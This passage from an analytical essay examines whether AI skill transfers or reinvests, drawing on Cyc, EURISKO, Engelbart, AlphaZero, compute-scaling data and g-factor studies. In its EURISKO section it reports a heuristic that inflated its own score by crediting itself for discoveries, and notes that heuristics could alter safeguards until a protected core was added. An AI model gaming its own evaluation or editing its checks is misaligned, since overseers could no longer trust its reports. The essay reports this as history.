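Cyc accumulated knowledge without overwriting what it already held, but putting that knowledge to use was harder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but adds that he never managed to use it himself. Chaudhri, Baru and 30 colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that researchers still want a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource of the kind Cyc was meant to be.

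Cyc's history is evidence against hand-coding, but not clearly against the knowledge principle. Modern language models contain a great deal of common knowledge and seem to depend on it. They get it from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had ruled this route out. They thought that learning couldn't get a system to the point where reading became worthwhile, and they included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes they believed would not come true.

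### EURISKO's victories

Lenat's belief that programs needed more knowledge came from two earlier programs he had built to make discoveries. The first, AM, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. It found concepts such as prime numbers and then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* explains that AM couldn't find new heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up, and that the obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too.

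This became EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976 and described in *EURISKO* (1983). It stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics. In one run, EURISKO followed a rule to generalise any heuristic that had often succeeded. It applied the rule to heuristic H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against making that kind of change. EURISKO had used its heuristics to improve the set slightly, which is reinvestment on a very small scale.

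EURISKO became famous for designing fleets for the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules, and then fight each other's fleets. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. EURISKO then used about 1,300 hours of computing time to change the design, simulate battles and turn the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

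The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5 of the enemy's 20. After five exchanges the enemy had no ships left. Lenat, who had never played the game before, won the tournament.

The organisers then changed the rules, which made most of the designs illegal or useless. EURISKO's more general heuristics about the game still worked, especially the heuristic of going almost to the extreme on any design choice. Lenat used them to win again in 1982 with a very different fleet, which was fast and unarmoured. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg on the AI Alignment Forum, the organisers then told him that they would cancel the competition if he entered again.

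EURISKO's second victory redeployed written skill as well as a method, but only from one version of a game to another. Lenat also tried the program on Go, using general strategies he had taken from chess and bridge, such as the feint and the trap. The program found ways to apply them to Go, but he reports that it never played at a very high level.

People still disagree about how much credit EURISKO deserves for Lenat's Traveller wins. A LessWrong post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that the wins are better evidence about the game than about the program. Battles were tactically trivial once both sides had chosen their fleets, so anyone who simulated enough of them might have found a winning design. A commenter on the post thinks Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using EURISKO for calculations that would have been tedious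 by hand.

Lenat's own account partly supports the sceptics. Each morning he reviewed the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, and he divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO. He also says that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, which suggests that a person could come close to the same design without EURISKO. But the game's designers had already run a detailed computer model and concluded that about 20 huge ships were best, so a computer alone was not enough to find the winning design. Lenat accepts that the program found loopholes rather than naval insights. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101.

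### Why EURISKO stalled

EURISKO did much less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered roughly 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of those was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, but its changes always produced bugs.

EURISKO also had trouble scoring its own heuristics. One quickly reached almost the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard, so Lenat finally had to put a small core of code out of their reach. A system that reinvests needs some measure of whether it has improved, and here the score rose without any improvement.

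Lenat gave two explanations for the limits of these programs. In 1983 he stressed how they represented knowledge. AM was written in Lisp, and it had done well because a small change to a short piece of Lisp code often produces another sensible mathematical concept. Heuristics took up much longer pieces of code, and changes nearly always broke them. Over six years Lenat's team divided the heuristics into smaller, more specialised parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to work. EURISKO suggested some of the divisions, but people made many of them. Much of the improvement in EURISKO's ability to improve itself therefore came from outside the program.

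By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum were blaming a lack of general knowledge, comparing the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. The two explanations have different implications for the comparison with capital. If representation was the problem, EURISKO needed a better method, and more knowledge in the old format would have helped little. If knowledge was the problem, the same method should have taken off once it had enough. Cyc supplied a great deal of knowledge without any such takeoff, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, though Cyc was a different program.

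### Engelbart and the UberTool

A group of people with good tools might manage what EURISKO could not. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think and, in particular, build better computer tools. His team built a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, and showed it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968.

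Forty years later, Hanson used Engelbart's team as an example in a debate with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson first imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are far below everyone else's, then enters and dominates most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

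Hanson thinks Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else he knows of. Engelbart understood very early which tools computers would make possible, and he had a skilled team that used its own tools to build more. Yet the team didn't become radically more productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is similar to his point about cities. A good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asks why a small team of AI minds should do better.

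Yudkowsky thinks "recursivity" explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He uses the word to mean how quickly what a competitor produces becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. In a later chapter, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argues that the researchers' brains still did most of the work after they had the tools. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a program, but it doesn't make the programmer better at deciding what to write. An AI that improved its own thinking would improve every later step.

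This is a plausible reason to expect AI to differ from office software, but it is a prediction about AI that Engelbart's history doesn't establish. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with tools do. We also can't tell how the loop would have gone with proper funding, because Engelbart's team broke up soon after its system began to work.

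In *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that machines have long helped to design machines. This casts doubt on arguments for an intelligence explosion, which often treat the moment when machines start to design better machines as a break with the past. Engineers lay out new chips with software that runs on older chips, and programmers use compilers, which translate their code for the machine, to build better compilers. Even EURISKO produced a new circuit component that performs two logical operations at once.

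Vinding is right that this kind of reinvestment is ordinary and hasn't caused an explosion so far. But in all his cases people still do an essential part of the work. In the growth models, that part limits the speed of the whole process, so the process could behave quite differently when people's part shrinks towards nothing.

### Architecture and content

The argument about Engelbart reflected a more general disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thinks it is mainly content, the many particular things a mind knows and can do, and he sides with Lenat in a chapter called "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky gives more weight to architecture, the basic design that lets a mind acquire content. He thinks one project with a better design might acquire the content very quickly.

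*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the short essay by Sutton that Alexander drew on, gives an account of 70 years of AI research that favours architecture, or at least simple methods. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training adjusts it towards what scored well. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which satisfies them and helps for a while, but that progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning, the two methods he thinks scale best. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

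Two of the four cases in Sutton's essay are ones that Lenat and Feigenbaum had exempted from the knowledge principle, so the essay refutes the principle less directly than it appears to. In 1987 they accepted that fast enough computers might be enough where the required level of performance is fixed, such as beating every human at chess or understanding spoken words in real time. They didn't exempt understanding a newspaper article, so language models are a more serious problem for them than chess programs are.

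Language models partly support both sides of the debate about architecture. Their method is simple and the same for every subject, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but their content is vast and comes from the writing of millions of people, which is close to what Hanson said about communities of tool builders. Sutton's lesson concerns methods and computing power, not skill. Search beat expert knowledge in chess, and learning beat it in speech recognition, but no chess program became better at recognising speech.

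### AlphaZero and the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaZero, a program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, shows the separation between method and skill especially clearly. It starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. It plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner. The improved network guides the next round of games, which provides the training data for a better player, so the procedure reinvests skill at the game in gaining more of it.

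Silver and colleagues used essentially the same procedure to train AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and in each game it beat the strongest program they tested it against. But they trained a separate network for each game, from random weights, for about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. They reused the method and the computers, but the skill learned in one game didn't transfer to the others. The chess network can't play shogi, even though the two games are related.

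AlphaZero's method also needs exact rules and a clear winner at the end. The exact rules let the program play millions of games in simulation. A hospital can't choose a winter staffing plan this way, because it can't test each plan millions of times. Lenat had similarly concluded from EURISKO that automated discovery works only where the program can carry out or simulate its own experiments.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about an earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because a simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of Go in a few days. Hanson thought success at a single game with simple rules was weak evidence about systems that have to do many different things.

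Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each, seem to show something closer to real generality. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for other problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaZero to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

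A year later, a version of DeepMind's general language model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the four and a half hours that contestants get for each day's paper. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental language model. Reaching this level no longer required a specialised mathematical system, though a company called Harmonic achieved a comparable result in 2025 with one that works in Lean.

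The Olympiad result doesn't establish that skill moved from ordinary language into mathematics, though that may have happened to some extent. The models' pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, and DeepMind gave Gemini further training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. Gemini is general in the sense that one set of weights can both write letters and prove theorems, which AlphaZero's separate networks could not have done. To find out whether practice at one task reduces the work needed for another, researchers have to vary the training and compare the results, which nobody did at the Olympiad. AlphaProof is a clearer case of redeployment, though again of a method, which researchers took from board games and applied to proofs.

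### A few cases, chosen by people with a view

These are a handful of projects from about 70 years of computing, and the writers who describe them usually chose them to make a point. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote about expert systems when thousands were in use. Sutton chose fields in which search and learning had already succeeded. Hanson chose a team that didn't take off, and a different choice could have made tool-building look far more powerful. Programs that failed early and quietly rarely appear in these accounts.

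The cases also differ in several ways at once. Between Cyc and the language models, researchers replaced handwritten logic with neural networks, gained far more computing power and trained on most of the world's digitised text. The later approach worked better, but we can't tell how much each change contributed. A single failure is just as hard to explain. Engelbart's loop may have been too weak, or he may have run out of money before it had time to work.

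EURISKO is unusual among the older cases because researchers could still test it experimentally. For decades nobody could check Lenat's account, and the LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO* reports that there had been essentially no follow-up. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how, in November 2023, a programmer who writes as White_Flame found Lenat's old files in a public archive of Stanford's computers. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". Researchers could use the working code to try to repeat the fleet design with and without the heuristics that revise other heuristics, and without anyone removing poor results by hand each morning.

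## Measured progress: what computing power and better algorithms bought in different fields

Case histories rarely show how much each factor contributed. But in some fields, records going back decades list both the performance of the best systems and the computing power they used, so researchers can estimate how much the extra computing power improved performance.

### Five fields over several decades

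In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. On such a line, every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in performance.

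| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error in forecast temperature | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | 43 percentage points | 85% |

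Weather forecasting is the easiest case to work through. For the US weather agency NOAA, the fitted line for forecasts three days ahead is

error in °F = 5.0 − 0.33 × log<sub>10</sub>(C)

where C is computing power in billions of calculations per second. With C at 1, the error is 5 degrees. At 1,000 it is about 4 degrees, and at 1,000,000 about 3. The first degree of improvement therefore took 999 extra units of computing and the next took 999,000. The actual error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year. If both trends continued, the next degree would take another 17 years.

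This pattern has ordinary causes. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computation. In chess, if each player had ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, a million.

The percentages in the last column include more than the effect of computing, because the fitted line attributes to computing the effect of anything that rose alongside it. Satellites and weather models also got better over those decades, so the 94% for weather doesn't mean that computers produced 94% of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues point to experiments in each field that show a causal effect. NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether doubling its computing power would improve the forecast. These experiments show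 that computing helps, but they don't measure how much of the past improvement it produced.

Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter check, comparing each change in computing power with the change in performance that accompanied it. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 0.33 to 0.21 degrees for three-day forecasts, and they found no clear effect for longer ones. In chess it fell from 242 points to 93, and computing power accounted for only 3% of the variation. They note that this check is severe, because programmers need time to make good use of a new machine. But they mention a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue beat him with vastly more computing power. Better algorithms must have contributed far more to chess than the remaining 12% suggests.

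The data are also limited in two of the fields. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate computing power. The oil result covers only BP, because the records for three other companies were too sparse or erratic to use.

Economists usually assume that output rises as a power of each input. For physical capital the exponent is around 0.25 to 0.4, so ten times the capital gives roughly 1.8 to 2.5 times the output. When Thompson and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to computing power, it matched the data about as well as the straight lines did, but the exponents were only 0.02 to 0.11. For three-day forecasts, ten times the computing cut the error by about 8%. The records therefore don't establish that steady gains require exponential growth in computing, but under either fit an extra unit adds very little, and computing power mattered so much because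 people added enormous amounts of it.

### What better algorithms added

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Grace (2013) tried to separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better hardware. Two of her six domains are similar to the hospital's staffing problem. Boolean satisfiability asks whether a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as every nurse's restrictions on a rota, can all hold at once. Mixed integer programming looks for the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of nurses on a ward, must be whole numbers.

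| Area | Typical progress | Part that came from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | One handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied by application | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Little, as the test machines were similar |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled each year | None, as the test machine stayed the same |
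| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in accuracy | No estimate |

Overall, Grace estimates that better algorithms contributed between half as much as hardware and as much as hardware. She warns that some of these examples probably overstate typical progress, because people had singled out integer programming and the physics simulations for their rapid improvement.

Grace didn't measure whether an advance in one area helped the others, but her data contain some clues. A better satisfiability program can help with any problem that people can write in the right form, whether it concerns nurses or circuits, but the gains have been uneven. On 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best time fell by an average of 35% over two years, yet a few problems took two to ten times longer. Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, compared with 9% for those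 that had taken less than one second.

The benefits of sharing ideas are hard to detect even within one field. Houdini's author said the program, then the top-rated in chess, owed much of its strength to ideas from open-source programs. Grace looked in the ratings for a burst of progress from such sharing and didn't find one.

Image recognition is the clearest case of a field that got help from outside. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15% in a major contest, while other teams had about 25%. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun said the team had used his "good old convolutional net" and that the difference came from running it very efficiently on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers had developed for computer graphics. Image recognition gained computing power from graphics, but no trained skill. This breakthrough also makes part of Grace's survey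 out of date. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises her report, adds that machine learning has progressed faster since then.

### How fast language models become cheaper to train

For language models, researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 900 chips to train today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency had grown about threefold a year, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pretraining. Later estimates are higher and vary greatly.

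Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(F) + b

where F is the number of calculations used in training, k is how much capability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

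Small errors in k make a large difference because k is in the exponent. With the same rise in b, the k of 0.20 from Llama 2 would give a factor of about four, and the 0.12 from Llama 3.1 would give about twelve. Ho and colleagues' full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Their central estimate also depends on the choice of models, rising from six to nine when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

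MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate comes from a line fitted to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least training computation, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. This measures how quickly developers can catch up with a level already reached. It may overstate progress in algorithms, because newer models may have seen some of the test questions during training, and because reasoning models do a lot of extra computation when they answer, which isn't counted.

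*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better training data. Several Epoch AI staff also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper. If most of the gain does come from data, these estimates reflect better methods less than they seem to. A better training procedure could help on any subject, whereas better medical records would mainly help with medicine.

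### Algorithms that need large computers

All these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more computing it needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together achieved only a 7.9-fold saving.

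Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the much larger models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest network they trained had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation.

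If they are right, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in computing power. Suppose nobody had improved on the first transformer, but developers had quadrupled their computing power every year. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have kept growing, so a researcher would have reported rapid algorithmic progress with the LSTM as the baseline and none with the first transformer as the baseline.

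A system that reinvested its intelligence in designing better algorithms might not benefit much from them without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which capability equals training computation (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, whereas doubling T raises capability to 400. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test.

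However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation of the same evidence. Developers expected to have more computing every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that suited large computers. If their supply of chips had stayed fixed, they might have found more algorithms that worked well on small computers. Past data can't rule this out, because computing grew throughout the period.

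Some improvements may also be hard to move between companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that an innovation may be secret, or may suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and software. In Becker's terms, such an innovation would be specific capital, even though it is a method.

### Specialised chips

Computing power might be becoming less general too. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe how computers became useful for nearly everything. Early machines were so expensive that only a few users, such as the armed forces, could justify buying them. Chipmakers spent some of the revenue on making chips better and cheaper, more industries bought them, and the extra sales paid for further improvements. A hospital that bought ordinary computers therefore helped pay for the better processors that flood forecasters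 would use.

They argue that this cycle is now reversing. As ordinary processors improve more slowly, the users with the most to gain move to specialised chips, which leaves fewer customers to pay for improving the ordinary ones. In a later article with the same title, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) expect some uses to be in a "fast lane" with powerful specialised chips and others in a "slow lane" that depends on general processors. According to MIT IDE, the research initiative where Thompson works, he concludes that the separate branches of computing "will provide fewer benefits to each other".

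The split has happened, at least in AI, where developers now train large models on GPUs and similar chips. Thompson, Ge and Manso also found that the cost of computing fell much faster for Go programs than for chess programs, perhaps because the Go programs had moved to GPUs. It is harder to tell whether the loss of customers has slowed improvement in ordinary processors, since they were already approaching physical limits.

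However, many fields can use the same specialised chips. The oil company Eni uses thousands of GPUs to model rock formations, and others use the same kind of chip to recognise images, play Go and train language models. Spending by any of these users can pay for chips that help the others. A chip that can only mine Bitcoin is a much better example of the fragmentation that Thompson and Spanuth describe. So computing has become less general than when everyone shared one kind of processor, but a GPU is still far more general than anything a flood model has learned.

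### Computing power as capital

Of the three carriers, computing power is the most like general capital, because it improved performance in very different fields and buyers can keep adding to it. But it is only an input to intelligence. NOAA's supercomputer, for example, can't forecast anything without a weather model.

When extra computing improves each task only a little, it is worthwhile to spread it over many tasks. On NOAA's fitted line, a weather service that increased its computing from one million units to ten million would reduce its error by only a third of a degree. An owner with ten million units could instead give one million to each of ten forecasting services, with little loss of accuracy in each. The owner could also divide the computing among ten different kinds of task, but would first need a good program for each one.

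## Correlations between abilities in people and in AI models

The owner could manage with fewer programs if ability at one kind of task usually came with ability at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Alexander relied on it when he compared intelligence to strength. AI models show the same pattern on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. But the pattern has several possible causes, and some of them don't involve a capacity that could be moved from one task to another.

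### How factor analysis extracts g

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws partly on one general ability, g, and partly on something specific to that test:

score on a test = loading × g + specific part

A test's loading measures how much it depends on g. If scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary then correlates with arithmetic at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and with puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.56.

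Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers use factor analysis to estimate each test's loading from the correlations between tests. In this example, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of vocabulary's loading. With more tests, no set of loadings matches every correlation exactly, so researchers look for the best fit. They add more factors if a single one leaves too much unexplained.

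A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. If k tests all correlate at r, this sum, called the first component, accounts for a share of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For ten tests that correlate at 0.4, the share is 46%, and for ten unrelated tests it is 10%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the share is typically 40–60% for people. He also cites a finding that the g factors from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, so g doesn't depend much on which tests researchers choose.

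Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause. A student's average mark summarises their exam results, but it didn't cause any of them. Factor analysis shows that g is a good summary of people's scores, but psychologists still disagree about why those scores correlate.

### Investment theory and mutualism

In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid ability, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which consists of their accumulated knowledge and familiar ways of learning more. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) uses the two men's letters to show that Cattell took the distinction from Donald Hebb and renamed it.

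*Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* describes Cattell's investment theory, in which babies are born with fluid ability and form crystallised ability by using fluid ability on the world around them. For example, a child who is quick to work out what a new word must mean will learn more words from the same book. Later psychologists added that crystallised ability also depends on a child's opportunities and on how much they enjoy learning.

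This theory is very close to the comparison with capital. A person invests one general ability in whatever they study, and vocabulary and arithmetic correlate because the same ability helped build both. However, the main product is knowledge rather than more fluid ability, so the theory describes investment better than it describes reinvestment.

The evidence is mixed for the theory that fluid ability helps people build crystallised ability. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) tested 341 German school students twice, a year apart. Students with higher fluid ability at the start did not gain significantly more crystallised ability over the year. A year may be too short for the effect to show, but the theory predicts some difference.

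In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that they adapted a model from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another. For each ability x<sub>i</sub>, growth is

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>

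Here a<sub>i</sub> sets the speed of growth, K<sub>i</sub> is the level the ability would reach without help, and M<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when each ability equals its K plus the help it gets from the others.

The table shows four imaginary children whose vocabulary and reasoning help each other, with M equal to 0.5 in both directions.

| Child | Vocabulary without help | Reasoning without help | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
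|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Without help, the two abilities are unrelated across the four children. With help, the abilities' final levels correlate at 0.8, and one component accounts for 90% of the variation. A psychologist who saw only the final scores would find a strong g, although nothing in the model corresponds to it.

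*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* compared the theories using data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than g theory or investment theory. This doesn't prove that vocabulary improves reasoning, because something else, such as a good school, could have caused both the larger vocabularies and the later gains in reasoning.

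The theories predict different effects from improving a single ability. If g is a fixed trait that causes test scores, vocabulary lessons don't improve reasoning, but in the mutualism model they do. Lessons that raised child A's unaided vocabulary from 3 to 6 would put A in the same position as child C, raising A's final reasoning from 6 to 8. A single general resource and transfer between abilities can therefore each exist without the other. As *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes, the links between abilities can also be weak, indirect or one-way, so two abilities can correlate even if neither helps the other directly.

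Mutualism also includes a kind of reinvestment, since better vocabulary improves reasoning, which then improves vocabulary further. How much the abilities gain depends on M. Two abilities with the same K both level off at K/(1 − M), which is twice K if M is 0.5 and ten times K if M is 0.9. If M is 1 or more, they never stop growing.

### One number for each AI model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure something like g in AI models. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed to put models on a single scale, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

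predicted score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

A computer adjusts C, D and α together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. An old model might have been tested only on easy ones and a new model only on hard ones, but the scores of models tested on both kinds show how much harder the hard ones are. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

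On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' predictions from the index accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. This accuracy is better evidence for a single underlying capacity than the fact that the index is a single number, which, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, doesn't show that such a capacity exists.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses much the same data without assuming a single dimension. The first principal component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and every benchmark counts positively towards it. The second component is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at long tasks with software tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the article calls the component "Claudiness".

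Earlier studies found a similar pattern. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues described the abilities of language models with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. That same year, Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict how models would do on new tasks, and called the method observational scaling laws.

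More recent estimates of the largest dimension's share vary widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *BenchScope* (2026) reports the share within each of two programming benchmarks, 50.5% for SWE-bench Verified and 16.5% for BigCodeBench.

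The first component can account for a small share of the variation between questions within a benchmark but a large share of the variation between benchmarks. Suppose that any two questions correlate at only 0.1. In a set of 100 such questions, the first component accounts for about 11% of the variation. But models' averages on those 100 questions would correlate at about 0.92 with their averages on another 100, because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of single questions. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether researchers counted single questions or whole benchmarks as tests.

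The number of dimensions also depends on the method. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills. They assumed that the skills are uncorrelated and kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variation, and they don't claim that eight is the correct number. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) instead found that a single factor fitted well once the model allowed for a few extra links between benchmarks, such as one between a general knowledge test and an arithmetic test because both contained mathematics.

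However, Maimon and colleagues found differences that are not visible in an overall score. Two models with almost the same user ratings, 1322 and 1316, had very different skills. Two question-answering tests also depended on different factors, because one mainly required finding evidence in long documents and the other required graduate-level reasoning.

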